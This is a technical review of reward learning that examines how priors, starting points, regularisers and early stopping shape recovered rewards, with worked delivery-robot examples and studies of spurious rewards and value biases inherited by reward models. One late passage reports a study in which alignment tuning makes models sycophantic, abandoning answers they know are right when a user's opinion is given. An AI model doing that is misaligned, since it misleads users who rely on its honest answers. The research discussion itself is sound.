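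| Reward | Best behaviour from square 2 | Correlation | Distance with shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped goal reward, which only penalises moving left | Go right, to square 4 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Goal reward plus 0.1 for every move that ends in square 1 | Go left and bump the wall forever | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Reward fitted to the random robot | Anything | 0.999 | No reward left to compare |

The reward that produces exactly the right behaviour has the lowest correlation with the goal reward. The other two correlate almost perfectly with it, although one permanently keeps the robot away from square 4 and the other gives it no reason to go anywhere.

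Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Their distance, EPIC (short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first replaces each reward R with a canonical version:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn from distributions the researcher fixes in advance. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the averages inside the brackets by the opposite amount, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical version. EPIC then converts the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

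The random draws can include transitions that are impossible in the environment, such as jumping from square 1 to square 4, and a reward's values for those can affect the distance. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues developed a family of distances in *STARC* (2023) that can take the environment's transition rule into account. One member fixes some policy π and replaces the reward of each move with

R + γV(s′) − V(s),

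averaged over the possible next states, where V is the value of following π. This is the move's advantage under π, which shaping leaves unchanged. Each reward is then divided by its overall size before the comparison. The last column of the table uses this version, with a robot that moves at random as π. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound, from above and below, how much return an agent can lose in the worst case by optimising one reward instead of the other.

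These distances are designed to treat rewards that differ only by shaping as equal, so a method doesn't score better when its prior happens to pick out the unshaped version. They don't remove uncertainty about places the agent never visits. An error in the reward for a locked room, for example, still counts, by an amount that depends on the distribution or policy the researcher chose.

Another approach is to train a new agent from scratch on the recovered reward and score its behaviour with the true one, as Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) do in *f-IRL*. This avoids choosing a distance between rewards, and shaping can't affect the result if training succeeds. But a new agent in the old environment will tend to go where the demonstrator went, so this is a weak test of the reward everywhere else. Ni and colleagues also use their rewards after changing the environment's dynamics. This is a harder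 test because a reward that only encodes the demonstrator's habits is likely to fail there.

### The missing distance

Results from a planted test normally include only the distance from the recovered reward to the planted reward. They should also include the distances from the prior to each of these rewards. If the prior was already close to the planted reward, a small final error is weak evidence that the recovered reward came from the data.

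In Junca and Leiva's shop, for instance, the recovered prices ended up close to the prior and hardly any nearer to the truth than it was. Researchers can also measure how far the estimate moved in the right direction. With r₀ for the prior, r for the recovered reward and r* for the truth, the share of the way from prior to truth that the estimate has covered is

(r − r₀)·(r* − r₀) / ‖r* − r₀‖².

For the shop this is about 6%. The estimate didn't move far towards the shopkeeper's mistaken prices either, covering about 3% of that distance.

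In the quadratic picture with plenty of data, this share is an average of the data weights, where each component counts in proportion to the squared gap between its prior and true values. The share therefore depends on which objective the experimenter plants. For the delivery robot, it is 58% if the person dislikes sheds, as the prior assumes, and 32% if the person likes them, even though the method and the choices are the same.

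### Recovered rewards for simulated robots and games

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), whose method Koev later adapted, compared recovered rewards with the true rewards of five standard tasks. The correlations were 0.99 for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.99 for Hopper, 0.86 for the running robot Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong. The regulariser in the main experiments penalises the squared reward, so its reference is zero everywhere and doesn't contain the true reward, which makes this a fair planted test in that respect.

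The measure is more of a problem. Garg and colleagues calculated Hopper's correlation from the total reward of each episode. Shaping largely cancels in these totals, which is an advantage, but Hopper's bonus for staying up makes them depend heavily on how long the episode lasts. If the episodes varied in length, a reward of 1 for every step would also correlate well with the true totals, without anything being learned from the data. In the standard version of CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so any positive constant would have a perfect correlation of 1.

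Garg and colleagues report two comparisons on Hopper. Generative adversarial imitation learning reached 0.90, and SQIL reached 0.72, although SQIL doesn't learn a reward. It assigns 1 to the expert's moves and 0 to the learner's. A reward can also be calculated from the Q-values SQIL learns, and Garg and colleagues don't say whether they used that reward or the assigned one. Either way, 0.72 is a more sensible baseline for Hopper than zero. A stricter test would have added a second Hopper with a different objective, such as hopping backwards, to see whether the recovered reward changed to match.

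### Recovering a language model's training reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, planted an objective in a language model and tried to get it back. They took two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained them by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. The planted reward was the output of a toxicity classifier. Then they treated the trained model's text as expert demonstrations and the original model's text as inferior examples, and looked for a reward that scored the first above the second. The recovered reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. They report that it classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. (Their breakdown of errors on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, implies lower figures of 74.6% and 84.6%.)

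This apparent recovery may reflect how the training sentences were sorted beforehand. The expert examples were non-toxic and the inferior ones toxic, and each training step drew 50 of each. Fitting a layer to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones is how one would train a toxicity classifier, without trying to recover any language model's objective. If the planted objective had been something else, such as brevity, the same sorted sentences would presumably have produced the same reward.

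Some failed training runs provided an accidental control. In these runs, reinforcement learning hardly changed the model, so its text was nearly the same before and after training. From the smaller model's text, the method then recovered a reward that classified all 500 test sentences as non-toxic. The good results therefore needed a contrast between the two sets of text. This failure doesn't show whether the contrast in the successful runs came from the planted objective or from the sorting, because both were missing here.

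The failed run also provides a baseline. Its useless reward agreed with the planted reward on 64.2% of the test sentences, simply because the planted reward classified about that share of them as non-toxic. The larger model's good reward agreed on 72.0%, about eight percentage points better than giving every sentence the same label.

In a smaller demonstration with toxic and non-toxic adjectives, Joselowitz and colleagues removed all the toxic examples from the training data. Precision was still 0.64, compared with about 0.75 for the full method and 0.5 for guessing on a balanced set. They conclude that the method can learn what is good without seeing anything bad. But the underlying language model may already separate kind words from cruel ones, in which case the result would partly measure the prior.

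They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the good reward cut the share of toxic output from 5.6% to 4.1%, about the same as with the planted reward, while the reward from the failed run raised it to 8.8%. The good reward is clearly useful for reducing toxicity, but showing that it came from the language model would require pairing texts only by which model wrote them and repeating the procedure with a model trained on a different objective.

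### When random rewards improve a model

Scrambled rewards can give surprising results in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a neighbouring field where researchers supply the reward and a language model learns a policy from it. A program checks each answer to a maths problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these rewards with increasingly bad ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

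| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Someone who had tried only the first reward would have attributed all 29.1 points to feedback about which answers were correct, but most of the gain was available without that feedback. The same spurious rewards mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, so the result depended on what Qwen had already learned. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't, and training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to over 90%.

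Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because of clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.8 can gain 0.16, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive bounds on the effect and conclude that clipping makes the model more deterministic but provides no useful learning signal. They argue instead that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models.

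Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected instead that Qwen had memorised the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was 0%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Part of the gain may only have made up for the prompt template, which Wu and colleagues found had lowered Qwen's initial score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

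Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems. They took two checkpoints of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of a training stage with more task-focused data, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the average gain over 16 runs was 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since each comparison used the same data, the difference must come from the starting point.

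Luck strongly affects these averages. In the comparison with a 4.5-point average, the best run went from 13.5% to 80%, so the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points each on average. This may help reconcile the result with that of Wu and colleagues, who found training on random rewards unstable and saw no reliable improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in verifiable rewards, describes an analysis that predicts a model will drift instead of learning steadily when its rewards carry no information about correctness.

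Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure what a model can already nearly do. They connect this to an old worry about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read information out of a network. A probe may succeed because the network contains the knowledge or because the probe learned the task from its own training labels. Reward models raise the same worry, since most start from a pretrained language model. A coin-toss control on one such model, scored on a benchmark that may have been in its training data, can mislead in either direction. Running the control on several starting models, with new test problems and enough repetitions to expose a lucky run, makes the result much easier to interpret.

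## What the reward looks like early in training

The gains that Mao and colleagues saw from random rewards depended on the model's starting point, and the result of reward learning can also depend on where it starts. A method begins with an initial reward, and each training step replaces a little of it with what the data support. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, can therefore show which parts of the reward the data change, how quickly, and which parts stay the same.

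### Training time as a prior

Suppose the researcher fits the delivery robot's reward without any penalty. The weights for punctuality, the flowerbed and the shed start at the old reference values of 1, −1 and −1, and gradient descent moves them downhill on the loss. If the steps are very small, a weight θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = −h(θ − θ̂)

where θ̂ and h are the best-fitting value and the curvature, as before, and t is training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The distance to the best fit shrinks exponentially, which gives

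θ(t) = wθ̂ + (1 − w)θ₀, with w = 1 − exp(−ht).

This is the same weighted average as with a penalty, except that θ₀ is now the starting point and the data weight w has a new formula. The table gives w at three training times, with the corresponding weight h/(h + λ) under a penalty with λ = 1/t in brackets.

| | Punctuality (h = 9) | Flowerbed (h = 1) | Shed (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data weight at t = 0.1 | 0.59 (0.47) | 0.10 (0.09) | 0 (0) |
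| Estimate at t = 0.1 | 1.59 | −1.19 | −1 |
| Data weight at t = 1 | 1.00 (0.90) | 0.63 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
| Estimate at t = 1 | 2.00 | −2.26 | −1 |
| Data weight at t = 10 | 1.00 (0.99) | 1.00 (0.91) | 0 (0) |
| Estimate at t = 10 | 2.00 | −3.00 | −1 |

At t = 0.1, the punctuality weight has moved more than halfway to its best fit, while the flowerbed weight has barely changed. If training stopped there, the punctuality weight would be mostly learned and the flowerbed weight mostly assumed, even though the code has no regulariser.

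Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that stopping at time t gives an expected squared error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty) with λ = 1/t, whatever the features are. If both methods use their best settings, early stopping's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. Early stopping always gives the data at least as much weight as the matching penalty does. The gap is largest when ht is about 2.5, where early stopping gives the data a weight of 0.92 and the penalty gives it 0.72.

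No single λ reproduces early stopping exactly. In a direction with curvature h, the penalty that would give the same estimate is h/(exp(ht) − 1). At t = 0.1 this is 6.2 for punctuality and 9.5 for the flowerbed, and it approaches 10 as h approaches zero. So early stopping acts like a prior that is weaker where the data are more informative. Unlike an ordinary prior, it can't be written down before collecting the data, but it still determines part of the answer.

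Many training runs use a penalty and also stop early. If the start and the reference are the same, the data weight is

w = h/(h + λ) × (1 − exp(−(h + λ)t))

and either factor can hold the data back. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that stopping early no longer helps once the penalty is strong enough. A related result in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends the link between early stopping and squared penalties to a series of regression tasks, each of which starts from the previous estimate. Developers build reward models in a similar sequence, from a pretrained language model through instruction tuning to training on preferences, although those models are far from linear.

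Xu and colleagues learned a starting point from other household tasks, and found that weakening this prior by taking more gradient steps improved results on new tasks. Results kept improving with up to 20 steps, even when they had optimised the starting point to work well after one. They take the interpretation of the starting point as a Gaussian prior from Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*.

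### Where the starting point stays

The shed's weight stays at −1 throughout the table because, without a regulariser, the starting point acts as the prior in flat directions.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general result for linear models with a squared or similar loss. If many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started. This is because every gradient is a combination of the feature vectors in the data, so the weights can't move in a direction those vectors don't cover. Step size and batch size don't change this result, but some other algorithms end at a different perfect fit depending on the step size.

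When the person's choices about the flowerbed are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry loss has no best fit. Without a penalty, the flowerbed's weight keeps growing in magnitude, though ever more slowly, and the shed's −1 becomes smaller relative to it. Because the weights never settle under losses of this kind, Gunasekar and colleagues study the direction in which they grow.

A weak regulariser can take a long time to move a weight from its starting point to its reference. Suppose the shed's weight starts at 0, its reference is −1 and λ is 0.01. In a flat direction, the starting point's share of the estimate is exp(−λt), so the weight is about −0.10 at t = 10 and −0.63 at t = 100, and doesn't reach −0.99 until about t = 460. By t = 10 the other two weights have settled and the loss on the comparisons has stopped falling. An engineer would reasonably stop there and report a slight dislike of sheds,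 but that number comes from a reference of −1 and a run too short to reach it.

### Scoring the reward before any data

The easiest check is to score the reward at step zero, which is effectively a run with only the prior. When Xu and colleagues did this in houses that were new to the agent, the success rate was 25.3% before any demonstrations and 82.6% after five.

Reward models complicate this check. Developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a new layer, the reward head, that outputs a score. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that the head starts with random weights. The score before training is therefore arbitrary and reveals little about the prior, which is in the features (hidden states) that the head takes as input.

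Yang and colleagues also froze the language model and trained only a new head, which shows how much those features can restrict what a reward model learns. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost the same with 40,000 training pairs (63.9%) as with 400,000 (63.8%). With ordinary training, which also changes the features, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.1%.

### Measuring how far the reward moves

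The next step is to save checkpoints and measure each one's distance from the initial reward and from the reference reward. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance suits this because it ignores shaping and scale. The initial reward must rank some outcomes above others, though. If it is zero everywhere, its correlation with any later checkpoint is undefined, and so is the EPIC distance.

If the method starts at its reference, the first checkpoints will look like the prior. This is expected, because at t = 0 every data weight is zero, even for components that the data will later determine completely. A reward that still looks like the prior at the end of training is more worrying, but it may be harmless. Each reward weight moves by its data weight w times the gap between its best fit and its starting value, so it stays put if the data can't move it or if the data agree with it. Departure from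 the prior is easier to interpret. If the start and the reference differ, a squared penalty acting alone would pull the weights along the straight line between them, so any movement off that line must come from the data, apart from training noise.

Researchers can also compare the gradients of the data term and the regulariser to see which is changing the reward, though the comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's weights start at zero and λ is 1.

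| Push on the weight | Punctuality | Flowerbed | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the data, at the start | 18 | −3 | 0 |
| From the penalty, at the start | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the data, at the end | 0.9 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 0 |
| From the penalty, at the end | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |

When training has converged, the data's push and the penalty's push cancel in every component, whatever the data weight is, so equal gradients at that point don't mean that the data and the prior had equal influence. Adding up the pushes over the whole run doesn't measure influence either, because the two terms keep pushing punctuality in opposite directions with a strength of 0.9 for as long as training continues, and both totals grow without limit. Shifting a component's weight by 1 and comparing how much each push changes does measure it. For punctuality, the data's push changes by 9 and the penalty's by 1, so the data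 weight is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. For the shed, the changes are 0 and 1, so the data weight is 0.

The early gradients are still useful for the shed, because they show that only the penalty ever moves it. In maximum-entropy IRL this can be read off a map. As Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, write it, the gradient of the data term with respect to the reward of a state is

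(how often the demonstrations visit the state) − (how often the current model expects to visit it).

The gradient with respect to a location's reward is zero if neither the demonstrator nor the model visits that location. Training a neural network can still change the reward there, because the same parameters score every location, but that change is extrapolated from the locations that were visited.

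### Starting somewhere else

Starting a second run from a different point separates components that agree with the prior from components that the data cannot change. Suppose one run starts with weights of 1, −1 and −1 and the other with −1, 1 and 1, with no penalty in either. The runs then differ by 2 exp(−ht) in each weight.

| Training time | Punctuality gap | Flowerbed gap | Shed gap | Overall distance |
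|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 2 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 2 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 2.00 |

The overall distance falls quickly because of the curved directions, then levels off well above zero because of the flat ones. In a real run, a plateau can also appear because the curvature is small, the step size has shrunk, or two networks have settled in different minima. Training for longer without shrinking the steps helps to distinguish a slow direction from a flat one.

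If the runs converge on the same reward, the starting point didn't determine the answer, but a regulariser with the same reference in both runs may have. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when no true reward is available, rewards learned with different methods or data can be clustered, and the larger clusters are more likely to be correct. That is reasonable only if the rewards in a cluster don't share a prior. Changing only the random seed is a particularly weak test for language models, because every run shares the same pretraining.

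### Switching the regulariser off partway

Suppose the researcher trains the delivery robot's reward from zero with λ = 1 until the weights settle at 1.9 for punctuality, −2 for the flowerbed and −1 for the shed, and then sets λ to zero. The punctuality weight drifts to 2 and the flowerbed weight to −3, while the shed weight stays at −1 indefinitely. The shed weight is still a result of the penalty, even though the penalty no longer acts on it, because a run that never had the penalty would have left it at 0.

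For neural networks, the timing can matter even in directions that the data do constrain. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers for 200 passes through the data and varied when they applied weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Removing it after about 100 passes did not measurably change accuracy on new images. Introducing it only after 50 passes raised the error from 5% to 7%, although the final objective was the same as in a run that had it from the start. The parameters kept moving after each switch, so the networks weren't stuck.

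With a convex loss, such as the delivery robot's loss with a penalty, the final minimum doesn't depend on what happened earlier in training, but the outcome for Golatkar and colleagues' networks evidently did. Reward networks may not behave exactly like image classifiers, but the result is a good reason to distrust a test that removes the regulariser late in training. If nothing changes when the regulariser is removed, it may already have had its effect. A better test is to compare the run with one that never had the regulariser.

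### A cost map made by hand

Wulfmeier and colleagues deliberately chose their network's starting parameters to teach a driving system about places where people rarely drive. The network takes a grid of laser readings around a vehicle and outputs a cost for each location. They had 25,000 demonstrations from 13 drivers in central Milton Keynes, England. The data gradient is zero away from the drivers' paths and the planned paths, so a network that started from random parameters produced noisy costs and artificial obstacles there.

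They therefore trained the network in two stages. First it learned to reproduce a cost map that a hand-written rule had generated from the laser readings, which gave it feedback on every location. The rule marks a location as an obstacle if the heights of the points detected there vary by more than a threshold, then enlarges each obstacle by the size of the vehicle. The second stage is ordinary IRL on the demonstrations, with no term involving the hand-made map. This two-stage training resembles the approach of Shah and colleagues, who trained a planner to be optimal before showing it any demonstrations, except that here the first stage supplies a reward.

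| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood of the drivers' paths | Distance from the drivers' paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made map | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| IRL from a random start | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| IRL from the hand-made map | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. The first row is close to a prior-only run, though Wulfmeier and colleagues scored the map itself, not the network trained to copy it. Training on the demonstrations without the prior gave about 92% of the total improvement in likelihood and about 65% of the total improvement in distance, so the starting point mattered more for distance. The hand-made map's likelihood may be poor partly because nobody had fitted its scale to the drivers. Each method has a single figure in each column, with no spread across repeated runs, and the likelihood difference between the two starts is small.

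Stronger evidence comes from places where the hand-made rule is wrong. The rule marks slopes as obstacles because their height varies too much, and it can miss stairs because each step falls within the threshold. After IRL, the network that started from the map treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. These corrections can't have come from the map. Demonstrations can teach the network about stairs even though nobody drives on them. If the cost of stairs is low, the planner goes over them while the drivers don't, and the gradient from this difference raises the cost.

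Wulfmeier and colleagues also compared how well the costs separated real trajectories from artificial ones that end in a collision. The hand-made map accepted no collisions but rejected much of the terrain that people could drive on. IRL from a random start accepted more of that terrain but made more mistakes. Starting IRL from the map recovered most of the lost precision.

All the learned cost functions show extra obstacles about 13 metres from the vehicle, which is the length of the recorded trajectories. The planner sometimes went further and the recordings never did, so the gradient updates raised the cost of everything beyond that distance. The extra obstacles came from neither the map nor the drivers' preferences, but a reader who knew only that the costs were learned from demonstrations might conclude that drivers avoid distant places.

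Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped the second stage of training early and found that it needed fewer iterations after pretraining. Stopping early strengthens the influence of the hand-made prior in places with little feedback. A map of how the reward changed between the two stages would have shown where the prior survived, and they could have checked that map against the data gradient.

### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

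*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest study of how a prior fades during reward learning. It compares reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Each reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preferences.

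To measure this more systematically, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("family", "friends"). Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which indicates that the models were not simply ranking certain words highly regardless of the question.

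These ten models differed in training data and size as well as family, so the researchers also looked at the language models themselves. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave the words. These probabilities are the best available substitute for a score at step zero, since a random reward head can't provide one.

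They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to an answer, its score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The score is high for answers that Llama favours and close to zero for answers that neither model would give. "Freedom" came top and "Love" second from the bottom, just above a piece of formatting. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To check its validity, the score was tested on a copy of Gemma trained to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". The score's top ten answers were those ten words.

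### The same preferences from two starting points

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, starting from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or Gemma 2 2B and using identical data and settings. They trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and scored the whole vocabulary with each one.

The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". This is what we would expect from the example with two starting points if the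 preferences determined part of the ranking and the base model determined the rest.

The rankings kept changing despite the plateau. At step 4,000, the rank correlation with the final ranking was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model, so roughly one pair of tokens in eight was still in the opposite order. For the Gemma-based model, the correlation was about 0.85. The later changes in the rankings did not close the gap.

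The first checkpoint, at step 1,000, is rather late for a study of early training. With 16 comparisons per step, each model had already processed 16,000 comparisons. The gap must have appeared during those steps, because a random head has no systematic preference for "Love" or "Freedom". Most likely, the preferences taught the head to reward good answers, and the features inherited from the base model determined which words counted as good. If so, the gap came from an interaction between the base model and the data.

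Christian and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and they estimate that overcoming it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

Either more varied evidence or longer training may have closed the gap. Each run went through its data twice, so the run with 106,000 comparisons also took about eight times as many steps as the run with 13,000. In the quadratic picture with an averaged loss, adding more comparisons of the same kind leaves the curvature unchanged, and the data weight grows only because t does. The plateau on Skywork is some evidence that longer training alone didn't close the gap, unless the step size was shrinking. Training for sixteen passes through the 13,000 comparisons would help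 to separate the two explanations.

The gap was harder to close in an extension with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one did. On Skywork, its gap did not narrow and may have widened, and its difference from the Llama-based model persisted with 106,000 comparisons. Testing whether Qwen's own word probabilities lean towards communion would be a good check on the claim that reward models inherit this bias.

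### A gap after 630,000 comparisons

Christian and colleagues also scored two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and then on Skywork. The two models still differed strikingly. If only the amount of training data mattered, this gap should have been the smallest.

Yang and colleagues had used a regulariser. They keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward head and train both on the same hidden states, minimising

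(1 − α) × (loss on the comparisons) + α × (loss on generating text).

The second term keeps the hidden states useful for writing text, so that training the reward head doesn't distort them too much. It contains no reference reward. The reward is built from these hidden states, and Christian and colleagues suggest that preserving them may also preserve the base model's values.

That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because Yang and colleagues' models also differ from the others in their data and training stages. The comparison doesn't include a run with the same data and α set to zero. The regulariser did raise accuracy on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 70.3% to 78.7% with 40,000 comparisons and from 73.4% to 79.8% with 400,000. Removing it to reduce inherited values might therefore make the reward model less accurate at judging unfamiliar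 answers.

### How far the result reaches

The training experiments cover two value dimensions and models of two or three billion parameters, and the training curves come from a single question with one-word answers. Christian and colleagues found similar differences in finished reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, and on five other moral dimensions, but did not track those differences during training. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and learns a restricted correction to them, and this may have kept the reward models closer to their starting points than full training would have.

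It is also unclear which reward model was closer to the preferences of the people it learned from. The gap shows that the comparisons and the training procedure didn't determine how to rank "Freedom" against "Love". Those people might have ranked the words as either model did, or had no common view.

A comparison between base models also needs a measure of ordinary variation between runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) includes one in its study of cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The study trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's, with three random seeds for every combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction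 data did. Random seeds caused some variation, but not enough to hide the pattern. The study tested models that answer questions, but the same design would apply directly to reward models.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of language models as they were trained on feedback. They asked each model what a speaker would say in situations such as being served a friend's disappointing cake. From the answers, they inferred how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two well. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses an established model of polite speech, with a uniform prior over its parameters.

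Eight training runs covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, the dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on information, and the one that stresses harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But with either dataset, Qwen continued to put more weight on information than Llama did.

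With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, all four runs did converge on one measure, ending with a similar balance between the informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project. All four used the same reward model, which others had trained partly on both datasets, so this agreement may come from that model and not from the feedback that Murthy and colleagues varied. An initial round of training on the preferred answers may also have reduced the differences between runs. Standard versions of both algorithms penalise departures from the model at the start of this stage, so some persistence is expected.

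The training algorithm can affect a model's final values. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that different algorithms led to different values even with identical synthetic preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models favour the styles of particular language models, among other biases. Their finding is related to Christian and colleagues' result but doesn't replicate it, because scoring finished reward models can't show whether a bias came from the base model or from the preferences.

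Some biases become strong only during later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, makes a model abandon an answer it knows to be right. In one model family, the rate rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The pretrained models' internal activity already contained a faint trace of the bias, which later training amplified three- to fivefold. A reward model built on the fine-tuned version would start with the stronger bias, so a researcher tracing the source of its prior also needs to examine checkpoints from before fine-tuning.

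## Bayesian measures of how much the data added

When a reward weight stays near its starting value throughout training, the data may agree with that value or may contain no information about the weight, and saved checkpoints can't always show which. A Bayesian method can separate the two cases because it gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Data that agree with the prior narrow the distribution without moving its centre.

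### Contraction and overlap

Posterior contraction is the share of the prior variance that the data remove:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance)/(prior variance)

With λ = 1, the delivery robot's prior has a variance of 1 in each weight. The person's choices reduce this variance to 1/(h + 1), where h is the curvature, so the contraction is h/(h + 1), which equals the data weight. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each distribution.

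| | Punctuality | Flowerbed | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choices | 1 ± 1 | −1 ± 1 | −1 ± 1 |
| After the choices | 1.9 ± 0.32 | −2 ± 0.71 | −1 ± 1 |
| Contraction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overlap of the two distributions | 36% | 54% | 100% |

*Simulation-based inference of developmental EEG maturation with the spectral graph model*, which fits a model of brain signals, uses this formula and takes a lack of contraction as a sign that the data do not inform a parameter. It also warns that parameters can contract and still be impossible to determine individually if they depend strongly on each other in the posterior. The weights for the school and the bridge, which always occur together, are an example. If each starts with a variance of 1, each ends with a variance of 0.5, so both look half learned, although the contraction is 1 for their sum and 0 for their difference.

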